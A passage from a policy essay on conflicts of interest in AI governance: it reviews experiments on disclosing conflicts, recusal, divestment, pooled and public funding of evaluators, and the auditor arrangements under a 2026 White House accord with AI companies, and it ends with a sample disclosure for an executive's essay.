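| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' average suggestion by $4.00. Estimators who knew about the conflict were more suspicious and guessed $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 for those who did not know. But this extra discount of $2.67 offset only two thirds of the extra exaggeration, so their guesses ended up $1.33 higher. They earned less than the estimators who did not know about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

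Cain and colleagues gave two reasons why the advisers exaggerated. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount the advice can exaggerate to compensate, as a seller raises the asking price before a negotiation. Disclosure may also make exaggeration feel fair because the estimator has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. The estimators had no way of knowing how large the bias was, and people tend to stay too close to a figure they have heard, even when they have good reason to ignore it.

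An executive who opens an essay by admitting to a large shareholding might likewise feel freer to exaggerate, and readers might be too impressed by the candour to discount the argument enough. This is a guess, because the students were strangers playing for small sums, with no reputation to lose, whereas journalists and rivals will spend years checking the claims of an executive who exaggerates in public.

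### When disclosure works better

Later experiments changed some of these conditions and got different results. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) let people who received advice pay to punish their advisers, and disclosure then reduced the bias in the advice. In public debate, voters, customers and employees can also punish an executive they think has misled them, but few will do so over an exaggerated risk estimate.

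Advisers may also avoid a conflict of interest if they would have to disclose it. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive to give biased advice. Those who would have to disclose the incentive refused it more often. This is probably the best argument for disclosure rules in AI, but it applies mainly to ties that are easy to give up, such as a consulting contract that a professor could turn down before testifying. It applies less to founders, who cannot easily give up their ties to their companies.

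How people learn of a conflict of interest also matters. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that when an adviser disclosed a conflict, people trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A senator questioning a famous witness in person would therefore feel more of this pressure than someone reading an essay at home, which is a reason for committee staff to circulate witnesses' interests in advance.

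Experts do not reliably adjust for conflicts of interest by the right amount either. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded the trial as when the government had, and they marked down rigorous industry trials as well as poor ones. In *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review*, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which reviewers at a medical journal would see authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. Reviewers who saw the declarations gave papers an average score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who did not gave 2.70, a negligible difference.

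So the doctors may have reacted too strongly and the reviewers hardly at all. Neither group had been told how much bias to expect from a given tie, and no one could have said precisely. Readers of an essay about AI also have to judge the writer's ties without knowing how much bias to expect from them.

People who disclose conflicts honestly can also face more criticism than those who keep quiet. Gyges praised METR for its candour about its staff's friendships with AI company employees, then used the disclosure as evidence that METR was not independent. The criticism may be fair, but an evaluator that had published nothing about its friendships would have been harder to attack. Disclosure rules that apply to everyone reduce this disadvantage because no one can gain by keeping quiet.

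### Recusal and divestment

Recusal removes the conflicted person from the decision, whereas disclosure leaves the conflict in place for the audience to deal with. US law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances. Recusal works best when there is a definite decision with a date, such as a contract or a grant, and somebody else can make it.

The law also allows waivers. For members of advisory committees, officials can waive the ban if they certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The White House gave David Sacks waivers in 2025 for his work on AI and cryptocurrency. Waivers make some sense, because an AI committee with no one who has invested in or built the technology would be badly informed. But if a government waives the ban for its most conflicted advisers, the ban mainly restricts people whose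 conflicts matter less.

Recusal does even less to limit influence over the agenda. An adviser can sit out the vote on a licensing rule after spending a year persuading colleagues that licensing is the right subject. Public debate may not involve a vote at all. It would be unreasonable to ask Amodei or Altman to stop talking about AI, and an executive who did stop would withhold information the public needs.

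Withdrawal can also cause unexpected problems. Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023 because he was investing in other AI companies, which was a proper reason to leave. Two other directors left that year, and by November the board had only six members, so four were enough to dismiss Altman. When directors leave over conflicts of interest, the board needs to replace them quickly.

Divestment, or selling the interest, removes the financial conflict if the owner sells everything and has no arrangement to buy it back. American officials who sell to resolve a conflict can postpone the capital gains tax by putting the money in government bonds or diversified funds, which takes away one of the main excuses for not selling.

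Partial sales leave more room for dispute about whether conflicts remain. Sacks and his firm sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments when he joined the government. The *New York Times* later counted 449 stakes he had kept in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the newspaper's account of his conflicts, and some of those companies may have mentioned AI in their marketing but had little else to do with it. Still, outsiders cannot easily tell which of the 449 holdings a policy might help.

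Full divestment is close to impossible for founders who remain in charge. Anthropic's founders would lose control of the company if they sold, and other investors might read the sale as a sign that something was wrong. Divestment also would not remove every secondary interest. Altman told the Senate he had no equity in OpenAI, but his job, his standing and his place in the history of the technology all depended on the company's success. Divestment is much more realistic for evaluators, expert witnesses and officials, whose work does not require them to own shares in the companies they judge.

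### Pooled money

An evaluator or researcher can depend less on any one company if several companies pay into a fund and an intermediary decides who receives the money. If one company pays an evaluator's entire budget of $10 million, the evaluator closes when that company withdraws. If six companies contribute equally, the evaluator loses about $1.7 million, or 17 per cent, when one withdraws. If the law makes payment compulsory, a displeased company cannot withdraw.

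A good example from air pollution research is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, founded in 1980, which drew roughly half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers. When industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, the institute organised an independent reanalysis. In 2000 the reanalysis largely confirmed the original findings, which were costly for the companies that had helped to fund it. The arrangement worked because the government and the manufacturers had different interests, so neither would have tolerated an institute controlled by the other.

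AI companies have tried something similar on a small scale. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, administered by a nonprofit, the Meridian Institute. Philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt, both of whom had invested in Anthropic, also contributed. Pooling the money meant that no single company could cut off a researcher whose work it disliked. It gave much less protection to critics of the whole industry, because every large contributor wanted frontier AI to continue in some form.

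The intermediary also needs protection. If the companies choose its directors or decide each year whether to refill the fund, it has a reason to avoid grants that would upset them. Long funding commitments help, and so does a board where the companies have no majority.

### Public money

Public funding avoids the companies' interests altogether. Wei and colleagues recommended independent funding for people who work on AI policy, along with more technical expertise in government and civil society. In *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, favoured federal support for outside auditors and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This support could include computing power, data, training and help with access. NTIA also wanted the government to build its own testing capacity in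 case private auditors failed to provide adequate assurance.

The public testing backstop is valuable because it would not require the government to run every test. If public testers repeated even a few private assessments, auditors would know that somebody might catch a careless assessment.

Public money brings political interests. The British government told its AI institute not to focus on bias, and a new American administration can cancel its predecessor's programmes within days. Governments also buy AI for their armed forces and want their own companies to beat foreign ones. A state auditor might scrutinise chatbots for children closely but hesitate to criticise a model the defence ministry already uses. A budget fixed for several years and a director whom ministers cannot easily dismiss would reduce the problem.

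According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. That is an average of at least $200 million a year from each company, whereas the US National Science Foundation's AI safety programme with Open Philanthropy had $10.9 million in total.

Public funding does not guarantee evaluators access to company data. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can demand certain data from very large online platforms without relying on a company's goodwill. That right does not extend to the internal records of AI developers in general. Without a similar right, a publicly funded evaluator would still need the company's permission to see anything important.

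### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on AI development. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up internal controls and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball noted that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

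The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will also aim to have its board committee meet by the January date. There is no deadline for completing the audit.

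Oddly, the deadline for hiring the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards, which the companies are writing themselves. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules without considering whether those rules are strict enough. If the auditors advise on the standards in January, they may later have to judge their own work.

The companies choose the auditors and will pay them unless someone else offers to. Desai correctly points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. A developer could agree on a narrow scope with a friendly firm, leave out the largest risks and still keep its promise. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before work begins, use defined criteria and submit to independent review. She also sells accredited audits, according to Fortune's note, and a rule requiring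 accreditation would bring her firm business and might exclude newer evaluators.

Anthropic described the promise as one to work with "auditors or evaluators", wording loose enough to cover very different relationships. It first named METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. METR takes no fee, while Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc reported that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The independence rules for accountants bar most business partnerships between auditor and client, and a joint investment programme worth billions would be hard to reconcile with them. Anthropic has openly acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund this work and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Its openness lets critics make these points, but Accenture still has a commercial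 interest in keeping Anthropic as a customer.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the assessors were well chosen and the agreements might well satisfy the accord, but that they fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised on 12 September. If he is right, OpenAI could say it had met the accord without keeping Altman's promise.

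Enron's collapse exposed the problem with client-paid audits. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 with a law requiring independent directors, instead of managers, to hire a listed company's auditor. The law also barred auditors from most consulting for the same client and created a public board to inspect them. The board committees in the White House accord have a weaker role, since they will review the reports but need not choose who writes them.

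The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire and pay private firms to audit their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

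Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the rechecks. AI is also harder to audit than chimney smoke, which a second inspector can measure again, because honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were uncertain about it too. Random assignment would also be difficult because there are so few qualified evaluators, and several of them have ties to more than one company.

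Even so, the six companies could copy most of the Gujarat system. They could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign auditors from an approved list, and have a second team repeat a sample of the work. The White House task force that negotiated the deadlines is the obvious candidate to assign the auditors, but it has a conflict of interest of its own. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, was managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government. He would need to stay out of decisions about companies his former firm has invested in, regardless of any holdings he has sold since.

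Auditors also need the right to publish, or at least to say what they could not publish. For its October assessment of Anthropic, METR negotiated the right to reveal whether its findings depended on anything the company had redacted. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly how much was missing. The accord's auditors could ask for the same right before they sign.

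### A disclosure for an executive's essay

None of these safeguards covers an essay on an executive's own website, where disclosure is the only option for now. The experiments suggest ways to make disclosure more useful. A statement that the author "works in the industry" gives readers no basis for deciding how much to discount the argument. Figures are better, as is an estimate of how the proposal would affect the author's wealth, which others can check. The disclosure should also cover lobbying on the same subject, so that reporters can compare the essay with the company's private requests. It should appear at the top, so that readers see it before they read the argument.

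If the founder in the invented licensing example near the beginning wrote an essay in favour of the bill, she could put this above it:

- The author founded the company and owns 10 per cent of it, a stake worth about $2 billion.
- The licence proposed here would cost the company about 1 per cent of its annual revenue and some smaller rivals half of theirs. If those rivals closed, the author's stake could gain about $100 million.
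- The company is lobbying for the licence and against a competing bill on liability. Its written requests to legislators are on its website.
- The author has given money to two of the organisations cited below, and the company pays a third to test its models.
- Nobody outside the company has checked these statements.
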